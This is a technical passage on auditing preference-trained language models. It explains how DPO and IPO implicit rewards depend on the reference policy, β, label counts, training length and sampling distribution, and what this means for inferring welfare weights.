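The auditor needs the reference model that appeared in the DPO loss, which may not be the model that training started from. Liu, Liu and Cohan also ran DPO with more capable models as the reference instead of the model they were training. This improved the results when the two models were compatible, which they think depends on similarities such as architecture or pre-training data.

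Some developers may also run preference training more than once, with a new reference policy and a new β each time. Suppose the first round fits a reward r₁ with a β of 0.1, and the second starts from the resulting model and fits r₂ with a β of 0.5. If both rounds reach their optimum, the log-ratio of the final model to the original reference is

r₁/0.1 + r₂/0.5 = 10r₁ + 2r₂,

plus a constant for each prompt. If the first round used one group's choices and the second another's, a reward gap of 1 in the first group's choices counts five times as much as the same gap in the second group's. This correctly describes the combined effect on the final policy, but the five-to-one ratio comes from the two values of β. It is not evidence that anyone decided to favour the first group.

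With the intermediate model, the auditor could calculate the two log-ratios separately. To combine r₁ and r₂, they would still need to know how the two values of β compare, so here an unknown β does affect the ratios between welfare weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes other methods that change the reference policy during training, so the auditor might need more models.

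Developers do not always publish which reference policy they used. Lambert and colleagues found that this was unclear from the documentation of some DPO models, including Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models.

### Scores without a reference policy

An auditor without a reference policy might use the trained policy's log-probabilities alone. This is equivalent to assuming a uniform reference, whose log-probability is the same for every response and cancels out of each gap. In the example with a 90–10 reference policy, the auditor would find a gap of log(0.232/0.768), or about −1.2, instead of 1.

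For some models, a uniform reference policy is the right one. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) trains on pairwise choices without using a reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive its basic form from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. Entropy is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. If β is the size of the bonus, the optimal policy makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r/β), so

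r(x, y) = β log π(y|x) + a constant for the prompt.

The same formula applied to a DPO model leaves out the term −β log π_ref(y|x), so it overstates the reward of responses the reference policy was already likely to produce, relative to others.

When Lambert and colleagues dropped the reference policy for 14 models that they treated as DPO reward models, every model's average accuracy fell, by between 4.5 and 18.0 percentage points. The effect varied greatly between categories.

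| Category | Change in accuracy without the reference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chat, three Qwen1.5 models | +25.1 to +35.8 |
| Chat, the other eleven models | −16.2 to −1.7 |
| Harder chat questions | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning and code | −1.6 to +13.7 |

An auditor estimating feature weights from reference-free scores would therefore probably misjudge safety much more than reasoning. The Qwen models' improvement on ordinary chat is odd. With a reference policy, they had scored only 54–62% there, against 96–98% for the Tülu 2 models. One possible explanation is that the benchmark used the wrong reference policy, since Qwen's developers had not clearly documented it.

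A more recent paper, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), also found reference-free scores to be poor substitutes for a reward model. It compared language models, some trained with DPO, with explicit reward models trained on the same 1,000 pairs. It scored the language models by average log-probability per token, and none came close to the explicit reward models. The DPO models may still have learnt the preferences, since these scores leave out the reference policy that the DPO loss uses.

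### Response length

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so each additional token lowers it under both models. Subtracting one log-probability from the other removes most of this effect.

Without the reference policy, the score depends on response length. Suppose one response has 50 tokens and another has 100, and the tokens in each have an average log-probability of −1 under both the trained policy and the reference policy. Both implicit rewards are 0. With a β of 0.1, the reference-free score of the shorter response is 5 higher because it is shorter.

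The result also depends on what "uniform" means. If the auditor instead assumes a reference policy that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token has a log-probability of −10.8, and the longer response comes out about 49 ahead. A reference that is uniform over whole responses puts the shorter response ahead.

Small errors in the stand-in reference policy also add up over long responses. If its log-probability is 0.02 too low for every token and β is 0.1, the implicit reward of a 300-token response rises by 0.1 × 0.02 × 200 = 0.4 relative to that of a 100-token one. That is as large as the gaps that determined the weights in the two-group example.

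SimPO deals with length by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. Çağatan and Akgün stress that this is a practical fix and does not follow from the entropy objective. Dividing by length can change which response has the higher reward. A 200-token response with a log-ratio of 10 has a higher total than a 50-token response with a log-ratio of 5, but a lower average per token (0.05 versus 0.1). For a model trained with ordinary DPO, the auditor should use the total, because the DPO loss does.

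Developers can also penalise length during preference training. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens and α sets the size of the penalty. The reward behind people's choices is then

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + a constant for the prompt.

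In one experiment, the length penalty α was 0.01 per token. When comparing two responses, an auditor who did not know about the penalty would understate the reward of the longer one by 1 for every 100 extra tokens. If one group benefited more from detailed answers, its welfare weight would probably look too small.

The same researchers show why the length of a model's answers is a poor measure of how much people value length. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. Models trained on the data with ordinary DPO gave answers about twice as long on average, and their answers were longer when β was smaller.

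### Values read from log-ratios

When researchers know the reference policy, the log-ratio can track an explicit reward. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) trains two 3-billion-parameter models with DPO, compares each with its original version, and reports a strong linear correlation between the implicit rewards and an explicit reward model's scores. This supports using the log-ratio to rank responses, but the weight on a particular consideration could still have a sizeable error.

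Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use log-ratios to study values directly. They ask questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compare the probabilities that two models give to every possible one-token answer. The raw log-ratios are hard to use because tokens that neither model would produce can have large log-ratios. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 10⁻⁹, the log-ratio is 6.9. The researchers therefore multiply each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

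They tested this score by fine-tuning a small Gemma model to answer such questions with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and comparing it with the original model. When the test used the same chat format as the training, the weighted score placed all ten words in its top ten, but the raw log-ratio did not. This is the study's only comparison of a tuned model with the model it was tuned from, and the training used example answers instead of choices between answers.

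The weighted score is useful for finding what changed, but it does not preserve reward gaps. In the example with A, B and C, both reward gaps are 1 and both log-ratio gaps are 2. After weighting, the log-ratio gaps become 0.69 and 0.09, because C is rare under both policies. An auditor who used these numbers to solve for welfare weights would treat the gap between A and B as nearly eight times the gap between B and C.

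The study mainly compares Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models, which come from a different developer. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction from Gemma to Llama for all 21 pairs of models. Neither model in a pair started from the other, so no set of human choices produced the difference.

Christian and colleagues also trained explicit reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. The Llama-based reward model ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based one ranked words about relationships higher. With about 77,000 comparisons, this difference narrowed over the first third of training and then stabilised. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons, and even then these models still differed from one based on Qwen. The same people's choices can therefore produce different rewards depending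 on the starting model, so an auditor who uses an explicit reward model still has this problem. The researchers did not test whether the implicit rewards of DPO models differ in the same way.

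## Unanimous labels and unbounded reward gaps in DPO

Even with the right reference policy and β, an auditor may find reward gaps whose size means little. If every label on a pair favours the same response, a larger gap in its favour always lowers the DPO loss, so no finite gap minimises it. Most pairs in language-model datasets look unanimous, often because they have only one label.

### A response that always wins

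Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two responses, A and B, where people always choose A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite reward gap between A and B fits these choices exactly. In the optimal policy, the ratio of B's probability to A's is the reference ratio multiplied by exp(−gap/β). An infinite gap makes this ratio zero, so the optimal policy never produces B, whatever β is.

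A large β normally prevents this kind of collapse. With an even reference policy and a reward gap of 10, B's probability is about 0.005% when β is 1 and 27% when β is 10. But a gap of 100 fits unanimous choices better than a gap of 10, and it lowers B's probability to about 0.005% even when β is 10. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as people's choices become more consistent.

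Nearly unanimous choices cause a milder version of the problem. Raising the choice rate from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. The gap is 4.6 at a rate of 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, but an auditor would need hundreds of labels on a single pair to tell those two rates apart.

### Small numbers of labels

A small set of labels can be unanimous even when the population is divided. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, so the true reward gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The table shows how often a few randomly chosen people would all give the same answer.

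| Labels on the pair | All favour A | All favour B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.8% | 48% |
| 10 | 11% | less than 0.01% | 89% |

With one label, the best-fitting reward gap is always infinite, and it has the wrong sign a fifth of the time. With three labels, the gap is infinite when all three agree, which happens about half the time. Otherwise the labels split two to one, and the best-fitting gap is 0.69 or −0.69. No set of three labels gives the true gap.

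In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect each pair of responses to have one label, or at most a few, in many practical situations. Many prompts also have only one pair, so the developer often can't check a label against other comparisons.

Some datasets have several labels per pair, but developers usually merge them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. Both datasets originally came out with only the combined judgements, and the developers of HelpSteer2 had also removed samples with high disagreement. According to Zhang and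 colleagues, the standard way to combine labels is by majority vote. A pair on which annotators split three to one then looks the same as a pair on which they all agreed.

These votes remove information needed to audit welfare weights. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and they attribute most disagreements to individual preferences rather than mistakes.

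A policy might still learn the true proportions if it could not treat each pair separately. Suppose a dataset has thousands of similar pairs, each labelled once, and 80% of the labels favour the shorter response. A policy that could learn only a general rule about length would settle at a gap of 1.39. Fisch and colleagues analyse the opposite extreme, in which each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. They prove that every optimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, for any β. They consider this case more realistic than it looks, because language models can have billions of parameters, far more than the number of training pairs. Real models probably lie between the two extremes.

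### Growth of the gap during training

Training takes finite time, so the gaps in a real model are finite. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the push from each label, σ(−gap), weakens as the gap grows. The push never reaches zero, however, and a unanimous pair has no labels for the other response to balance it.

The next table compares how the gap grows for a unanimous pair and for one on which 60% of labels favour the same response. For simplicity, we assume that each update changes the gap by 0.1 times the average push of the pair's labels, and that no other pair affects it.

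| Updates | Gap, unanimous labels | Gap, 60% agreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.41 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.41 | 17 |

The reward gap for the second pair settles at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap for the unanimous pair keeps growing, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of updates. An auditor who finds a gap of 6.9 instead of 4.6 may have learnt only that the developer trained for longer.

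Fisch and colleagues point out that β can affect how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but not where it ends up. In this example, with ordinary gradient descent, halving β cuts the reward gap's growth rate to a quarter, because β multiplies both the gradient and the implicit reward. After 1,000 updates the gap for the unanimous pair would be 3.1 instead of 4.6. Two developers who use the same labels and number of updates but different values of β could therefore produce different implicit rewards.

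*Se-DPO* (2026) reports related changes in language models. It divides the implicit reward of a response among its tokens and compares checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. The ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit rewards moved closer to the final ranking during training, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints had limited overlap with the top 20% at the end. An auditor who attributes a reward to particular words could therefore reach different conclusions at different checkpoints.

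A large reward gap isn't a reliable sign of successful training either. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations with different values of β, learning rates and numbers of steps, on a benchmark that included airline, retail and banking tasks. One configuration overfitted, and its banking score fell to 0.01. The gap could be large even when the probability of correct responses had fallen, because it also grows when the rejected response loses probability faster than the chosen one. Whether the chosen responses had positive implicit rewards was a more informative guide for choosing a checkpoint than the size of the gap.

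Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the size of the gap to measure how hard it is for a model to distinguish two responses. They reason that pairs with small gaps are the hardest and the most useful for training, because DPO updates the model most strongly on them. They calculated gaps with an already trained model and its reference policy, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. In over 67.5% of cases, these models did better than models trained on all the pairs. The result supports using gaps to select training data, but it also gives an auditor another reason not to interpret a large gap as a large benefit, since some large gaps may come from pairs that were easy to learn.

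### Effects on the estimated weights

Suppose everyone prefers correct spelling, which matters little, and 60% of people want answers about a medicine to include an overdose warning, which could save a life. If each consideration behaves like one of the pairs in the table above, spelling has 5.9 times the feature weight of the warning after 100 updates and 17 times after 10,000. People agree about spelling because errors are easy to see and nobody wants them, and the loss turns that agreement into a large reward.

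Welfare weights can go wrong even when both groups get what they want. Suppose that on one prompt, response A is worth 1 more than B to group 1 and makes no difference to group 2. On another prompt, response C is worth 10 more than D to group 2 and makes no difference to group 1. Each pair has a single label, for A and for C. After 1,000 updates both gaps are 4.6, which gives the equations

w₁ = 4.6

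10w₂ = 4.6.

The auditor would report a weight of 4.6 for group 1 and 0.46 for group 2, a ratio of ten to one. Training longer raises both weights but leaves the ratio unchanged. Training treated the two labels identically, so the ratio comes entirely from how much each group had at stake. If the person who labelled the second pair had picked D by mistake, group 2's weight would be −0.46, and the auditor might conclude that training had given the group's welfare a negative weight.

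Real disagreements are often about less serious matters than overdose warnings. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, length was a cause of 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. The safety of the response was a cause of 16% in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. (One disagreement can have several causes.) The logistic loss gives the most weight to whatever people agree on, so it does not always favour trivial considerations, but an auditor can't assume that it favours what matters most to people.

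The sign of a reward gap is easier to trust than its size. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how often a trained model gives the better response a higher implicit reward than the worse one when some training labels are wrong. They prove that, given enough examples and good separation between the two kinds, the error rate on new pairs can stay close to zero even with many wrong labels. The guarantee holds for a limited number of training steps and a simplified model of the data. It also applies only to the sign of the gap, which shows the response that training favoured but doesn't determine any welfare weights.

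### Experiments with three and a thousand responses

Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three responses, with one label for each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. The policy had one adjustable number for each response, and the softmax function converted these numbers into probabilities. The researchers trained the policy for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine labels, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. At every value of β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always produced A. The results hardly varied between seeds. IPO, which sets a finite target for the gap, kept some probability on the other responses when β was large.

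The implicit rewards in such a policy still rank the options correctly, but they contain no information about the distances between them. The three labels would be the same whether B were almost as good as A or almost as bad as C. In either case, if training starts from the reference policy, the symmetry of the labels puts B's implicit reward about halfway between the other two.

In a larger test, the simulated people were indifferent between all 1,000 responses, so the ideal policy was the uniform reference policy. With 1,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs, each response appeared about twice on average. We would expect about 230 responses to have only losses by chance, and another 230 only wins. When β was small, DPO reduced the probability of some losing responses from one in a thousand to about e⁻⁵⁷. Larger values of β did little to keep DPO's policy near the reference policy. An auditor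 would calculate large reward gaps between responses that everybody considered equally good.

More labels solve this problem. With 100 responses, DPO's policy moved closer to the uniform one as the number of labels grew from 100 to 1,000. Language model developers can rarely collect enough labels for this, because almost every response is unique and appears in only one pair.

In another of the paper's examples, Azar and colleagues report that DPO eliminated a third response, C, after training on two labels, printed as A over B and B over A. Neither label involves C, so neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss constrains its probability, and the dataset as printed cannot explain the result.

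### Explicit reward models and underfitting

A defender of DPO could reply that an explicit reward model has the same problem. Azar and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy when both use the same data and β, even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their proof uses the facts that a reward's Bradley–Terry loss equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy and that every policy is optimal for some reward. If a policy had a lower DPO loss than the RLHF policy, its implicit reward would have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than the fitted reward, which is impossible because the fitted reward minimises that loss.

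The proposition assumes that a best reward exists, which rules out infinite reward gaps, so it does not cover unanimous labels. But the two losses are still equal in that case. Both keep falling as the gap grows, so an explicit reward model with no limit on its scores would also have no finite optimum.

In practice the two-stage method has some protection, because developers do not fit the reward model perfectly. Azar and colleagues note that regularisation makes the reward model underfit, which keeps its scores finite even when all the labels on a pair agree. The second stage then optimises a finite reward, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same explanation for DPO's tendency to overfit wrong labels.

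Zhang and colleagues found that explicit reward models can give moderate scores. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, a model trained on majority votes gave the winning response an average probability of 79%, which is a reward gap of about 1.3. A model trained on every individual label gave it 67%, a gap of about 0.7. Because these were new pairs, the results don't show how closely the models fitted their training labels.

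Finite scores can still misrepresent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models gave similar gaps to pairs with and without disagreement, even when trained on all the individual labels. They also trained a model to predict annotators' 1-to-5 scores directly. With combined HelpSteer2 scores, its average gap was 1.57 for pairs on which annotators agreed and 1.22 for pairs on which they disagreed. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was 1.34. An auditor who switched to an explicit reward model would avoid infinite gaps but could still mistake a divisive choice for a popular one.

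### Early stopping and label smoothing

The simplest way to keep DPO's gaps finite is to stop training early. Im and Li note that developers often fine-tune large models for a limited number of steps to avoid overfitting. If a developer stops when the loss on a pair has fallen from 0.69 to half that, the gap is 0.88 whether the preferred response is slightly or far better than the alternative.

Early stopping also changes what the gaps mean. At the start of training, every label's gradient has a weight of 0.5, so the gap grows in proportion to the difference between the shares of labels on each side. The ratio in the table begins at 5 because this difference is 100 percentage points for the unanimous pair and 20 for the pair with 60% agreement. An auditor could interpret gaps from very early in training as margins of victory in a vote, provided that all pairs learnt at the same speed.

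However, the model does not learn from all pairs at the same speed. Fisch and colleagues examine a simple model that ignores word order, and find that training reduces the probability of a preferred response faster when it closely resembles the rejected one. A developer who stops training early enough to limit this drop may underfit other pairs. The size of a pair's reward gap then depends partly on how similar its two responses are.

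Label smoothing sets a limit on the gap instead of relying on the stopping time. The developer assumes that a fraction ε of labels are wrong and replaces the DPO loss for each pair with

−(1 − ε) log σ(gap) − ε log σ(−gap).

*DARC* (2026) uses this form. According to *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Mitchell named the method conservative DPO in 2023, and other researchers have used the same loss to train explicit reward models. The second term adds a small push in the opposite direction, as if someone had chosen the rejected response. The two pushes balance when σ(gap) = 1 − ε, so the gap for a unanimous pair settles at log((1 − ε)/ε). If the error rate ε is 10%, the gap is limited to log 9, or about 2.2.

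Smoothing moves the gap closer to zero on a pair with split labels. If 60% of labels favour a response and ε is 10%, the adjusted share is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the gap is log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives a similar shift for training labels that contain errors.

In the spelling example, an ε of 10% therefore gives spelling 6.8 times the weight of the overdose warning. An ε of 1% raises the limit to 4.6 and the ratio to about 12. The ratio now depends on the developer's choice of ε instead of the number of updates. This helps an auditor who knows ε, since they can reverse the adjustment and recover the 60% share from a gap of 0.32. But when a pair has only one label, a well-fitted gap is always 2.2 or −2.2, and the auditor can recover only the label.

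The right error rate is also hard to know. Im and Li cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, and an ε of 25% would limit the gap to 1.1. If much of that noise is real disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues' results for other datasets suggest, the developer would be treating some people's preferences as labelling errors.

Developers with several labels per pair can keep the split by training on the proportion of votes, known as a soft label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each side and discards pairs that split evenly. A vote of three to one gives a soft label of 75%, and in DPO its optimal reward gap would be log 3, or about 1.1. Unanimous votes still have no finite optimum, so the developer would also need to smooth those labels. Four votes also give only a rough estimate of how a larger population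 would split. If 80% of people prefer A, four randomly chosen people will all choose it 41% of the time.

Khorasani and colleagues subtract margins from the gap inside the loss. The gap still grows, but the margins make it larger for strong preferences. In the earlier calculation, after 1,000 updates, a margin of 2 raises the gap for a unanimous pair from 4.6 to 6.5. After 10,000 updates, it raises the gap from 6.9 to 8.9. The difference stays close to 2 while the ratio keeps changing, so an auditor would do better to compare differences between gaps. The best-performing method in the study combined margins with an estimated noise scale for each prompt and an adjustment for response length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, judged by an explicit reward model and counting ties as half. These results show that the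 answers improved, but they don't test whether the gaps match how much people cared.

### Distillation from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues combine DPO with an explicit reward model. They first train the reward model on people's choices, then train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the reward model's gaps. The loss for a pair is the square of the difference:

(explicit reward gap − implicit reward gap)².

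If the reward model scores A 1.3 higher than B, the loss is zero when the gap in implicit reward is 1.3 and rises if the gap grows further. More training therefore moves the policy toward a fixed target instead of widening the gap without limit. Fisch and colleagues prove that with a finite reward and comparisons covering every possible response, the resulting policy is optimal for that reward.

Some developers instead use a reward model to produce soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes methods that replace each vote with the reward model's predicted probability, σ(explicit reward gap). The implicit gap that minimises the loss then equals the explicit gap, as in distillation.

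Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled pairs of summaries with an "oracle" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The oracle tended to favour longer summaries, so sets in which shorter ones usually won were misleading. When the longer summary won in at most half the pairs, every distillation method scored higher than both DPO and IPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which the researchers had not skewed, distillation from a single reward model made little difference. The distilled model's answers beat those of the starting model 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO, and the two methods won equally often in direct comparisons.

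Distillation makes the size of the gaps more stable, but the gaps now come from the explicit reward model. The policy's implicit reward approximately copies the explicit reward, including any errors from underfitting or from merging people's choices. If spelling has 11 times the weight of an overdose warning in the reward model, the ratio will be about the same in a well-distilled policy. An auditor could get the same information more directly by examining the reward model, if the developer has kept it.

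Fisch and colleagues' most robust version in the misleading sets used five reward models, each trained on data with a different proportion of longer winners. On each batch of examples, the policy matched whichever model was closest to its current implicit reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When the training data favoured short summaries, the closest model was often one trained on data that favoured long ones. The implicit reward of such a policy can combine several targets, so if an auditor finds weights that fit it, they cannot assume that any of the reward models had those weights.

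## Identity preference optimisation and what its log-ratio measures

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to keep reward gaps finite when all the labels on a pair agree. IPO trains on the same records as DPO, and an auditor can compute the same log-ratio afterwards. Under IPO the log-ratio measures a difference in vote shares, whereas under DPO it estimates a difference in utility if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

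### One objective for both methods

Azar and colleagues derive both methods from a general objective called ΨPO. The developer picks a function Ψ that never decreases, and the policy maximises

E[Ψ(p(y over y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the sampling distribution μ, and p(y over y′) is the share of people who would choose y over y′. μ might be an earlier version of the model that produced the responses for people to compare.

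For a fixed μ, this is the RLHF objective with the reward

g(y) = the average of Ψ(p(y over y′)) over responses y′ from μ.

The earlier formula for the optimal policy therefore applies, and β times the log-ratio gap between y₁ and y₂ equals g(y₁) − g(y₂). The quantity an auditor measures depends on Ψ.

DPO corresponds to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing y over y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. The policies can differ when the Bradley–Terry model does not hold. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses B over C, so B's average log-odds are infinite, but DPO puts B's reward only 0.31 above A's.

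IPO uses the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The reward g(y) is then W(y), the win rate of y against μ, and the optimum satisfies

β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) = W(y₁) − W(y₂).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the implicit reward gap can never exceed 1.

### The loss on labelled pairs

A developer could estimate every response's win rate and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, but this would be expensive. Azar and colleagues instead derive a loss for individual labels. Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Each label provides two observations, a win for one response and a loss for the other. The win gives h a target of 1/β, and the loss gives −h a target of 0. The average of the two squared errors is

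½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

Each label pulls the log-ratio gap towards 1/(2β). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss as (βh − ½)², where h is the log-ratio gap, so the target for the implicit reward gap βh is always ½.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, use an equivalent form in their code:

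−log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) + βh².

The first term pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one, with the same force for every label, however large the gap already is. The second pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, more strongly as the gap grows. IPO counts votes because every label pushes equally, whereas in DPO a label's push weakens as the gap grows.

The target of ½ applies to each label separately, and the policy cannot always meet every target. Suppose the data contain three labels, A over B, B over C and A over C. The gaps cannot all be ½, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The sum of squared errors is smallest when the gaps are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. These equal the differences between the win rates, which are 5/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C.

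The proof that the loss recovers win rates assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from the same μ, and that μ covers the same responses as the reference policy. Pairs like those for Olmo 3, in which the chosen response always came from the larger of two models, violate the first assumption. The log-ratio of a model trained on such pairs with IPO would not be a win rate against any μ.

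### Two responses and a unanimous vote

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and people always choose A. If μ samples both equally often, A has a win rate of 0.75, because it ties with itself half the time and beats B the other half. B's win rate is 0.25. The implicit reward gap is therefore 0.5, and if the reference policy also gives both responses equal probability, IPO's optimum gives A a probability of σ(0.5/β). This is 51% when β is 10, 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1. DPO's optimum would give A 100% in all three cases.

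More generally, if a share p of people choose A, IPO's gap is p − ½. With only two responses, this is true for any μ that includes both.

| Share choosing A | DPO's implicit reward gap | IPO's implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.5 |

An auditor has to know which method the developer used. Someone who applied the Bradley–Terry formula to an IPO gap of 0.5 would conclude that 62% of people chose A, even though all of them did.

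Azar and colleagues' simulations support the claim that β continues to limit how far IPO moves from the reference policy. In the earlier test with 1,000 equally good responses, IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large, but moved far from it when β was small, as DPO did. In the version with 100 responses, IPO needed a fraction of the labels that DPO needed to approach the uniform policy, at every value of β.

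A finite target can also be too small to change which response the policy favours. With a β of 0.1, the target for the log-ratio gap is 5. If the reference policy is e⁸ times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one, a policy with zero loss is still about 20 times (e³) as likely to produce the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this result in general. The log-ratio gap still has the correct sign, so the problem affects users of the model more than an auditor who has the reference policy.

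### Label counts and strength of preference

IPO gives a pair with one label a gap of 0.5, the same as a pair with a thousand unanimous labels and five times as large as a pair on which a thousand people split 60 to 40.

In the earlier example, everyone wants correct spelling and 60% of people want the overdose warning. IPO gives spelling five times the feature weight of the warning. Under DPO this ratio keeps growing during training, whereas under IPO it stays at five once training has converged, which makes IPO's result easier to interpret. Both methods still give spelling more weight than the warning.

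Welfare weights show the same partial improvement. In the example where group 2 had ten times as much at stake as group 1 and each pair had one label, IPO's gap is 0.5 for both groups. The auditor would report weights of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.05 for group 2, the same ten-to-one ratio as with DPO.

IPO also underweights strong preferences. In the two-type population, where a majority mildly prefers A and a minority strongly opposes it, A gets 51.7% of the choices despite its lower mean utility, so IPO's gap is 0.017 in favour of A.

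### Dependence on the sampling distribution

With three or more responses, IPO's log-ratio depends on μ. In the example with rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, the win rates give

W(A) − W(B) = 0.1 − 0.5μ(C),

where μ(C) is the probability of drawing C. If C makes up a third of the responses, B comes out ahead by 0.067. If C makes up a tenth, A comes out ahead by 0.05. The developer can change the winner by drawing C more or less often, even though nobody ranks C first.

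Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no fixed μ avoids this problem for all possible preferences. For any fixed μ, there are preferences for which one response beats every other in a majority vote (a Condorcet winner) but IPO does not rank it first. They also construct preferences with a clear majority order for which IPO can rank the best response anywhere except last, depending on μ. If the developer can choose μ to suit the preferences, some choice always puts the Condorcet winner first. Their proof suggests drawing preferred responses more often, as in the example with fewer draws of C.

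μ does not affect the order when preferences get consistently stronger as responses get further apart in the ranking. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. Even then, μ affects the sizes of the gaps. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, so both true gaps are 1.

| μ for A, B and C | IPO's gap, A over B | IPO's gap, B over C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
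| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO has an advantage over IPO for an auditor. Suppose every annotator judges by the sum of two groups' utilities, so the groups have equal weights. Suppose also that only group 1 benefits from A over B, and only group 2 benefits from B over C. With unlimited data, DPO would find a gap of 1 for both pairs in every row. From the IPO model, an auditor would instead report a ratio of about 1.3 to 1 in favour of group 1 in the second row, and the reverse in the third.

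Chen and colleagues prove that drawing better responses more often widens the gaps between the good ones under certain conditions, including a few good responses and a long tail of bad ones. A dataset from a strong model could therefore make small differences in quality look larger than a dataset from a weak model would.

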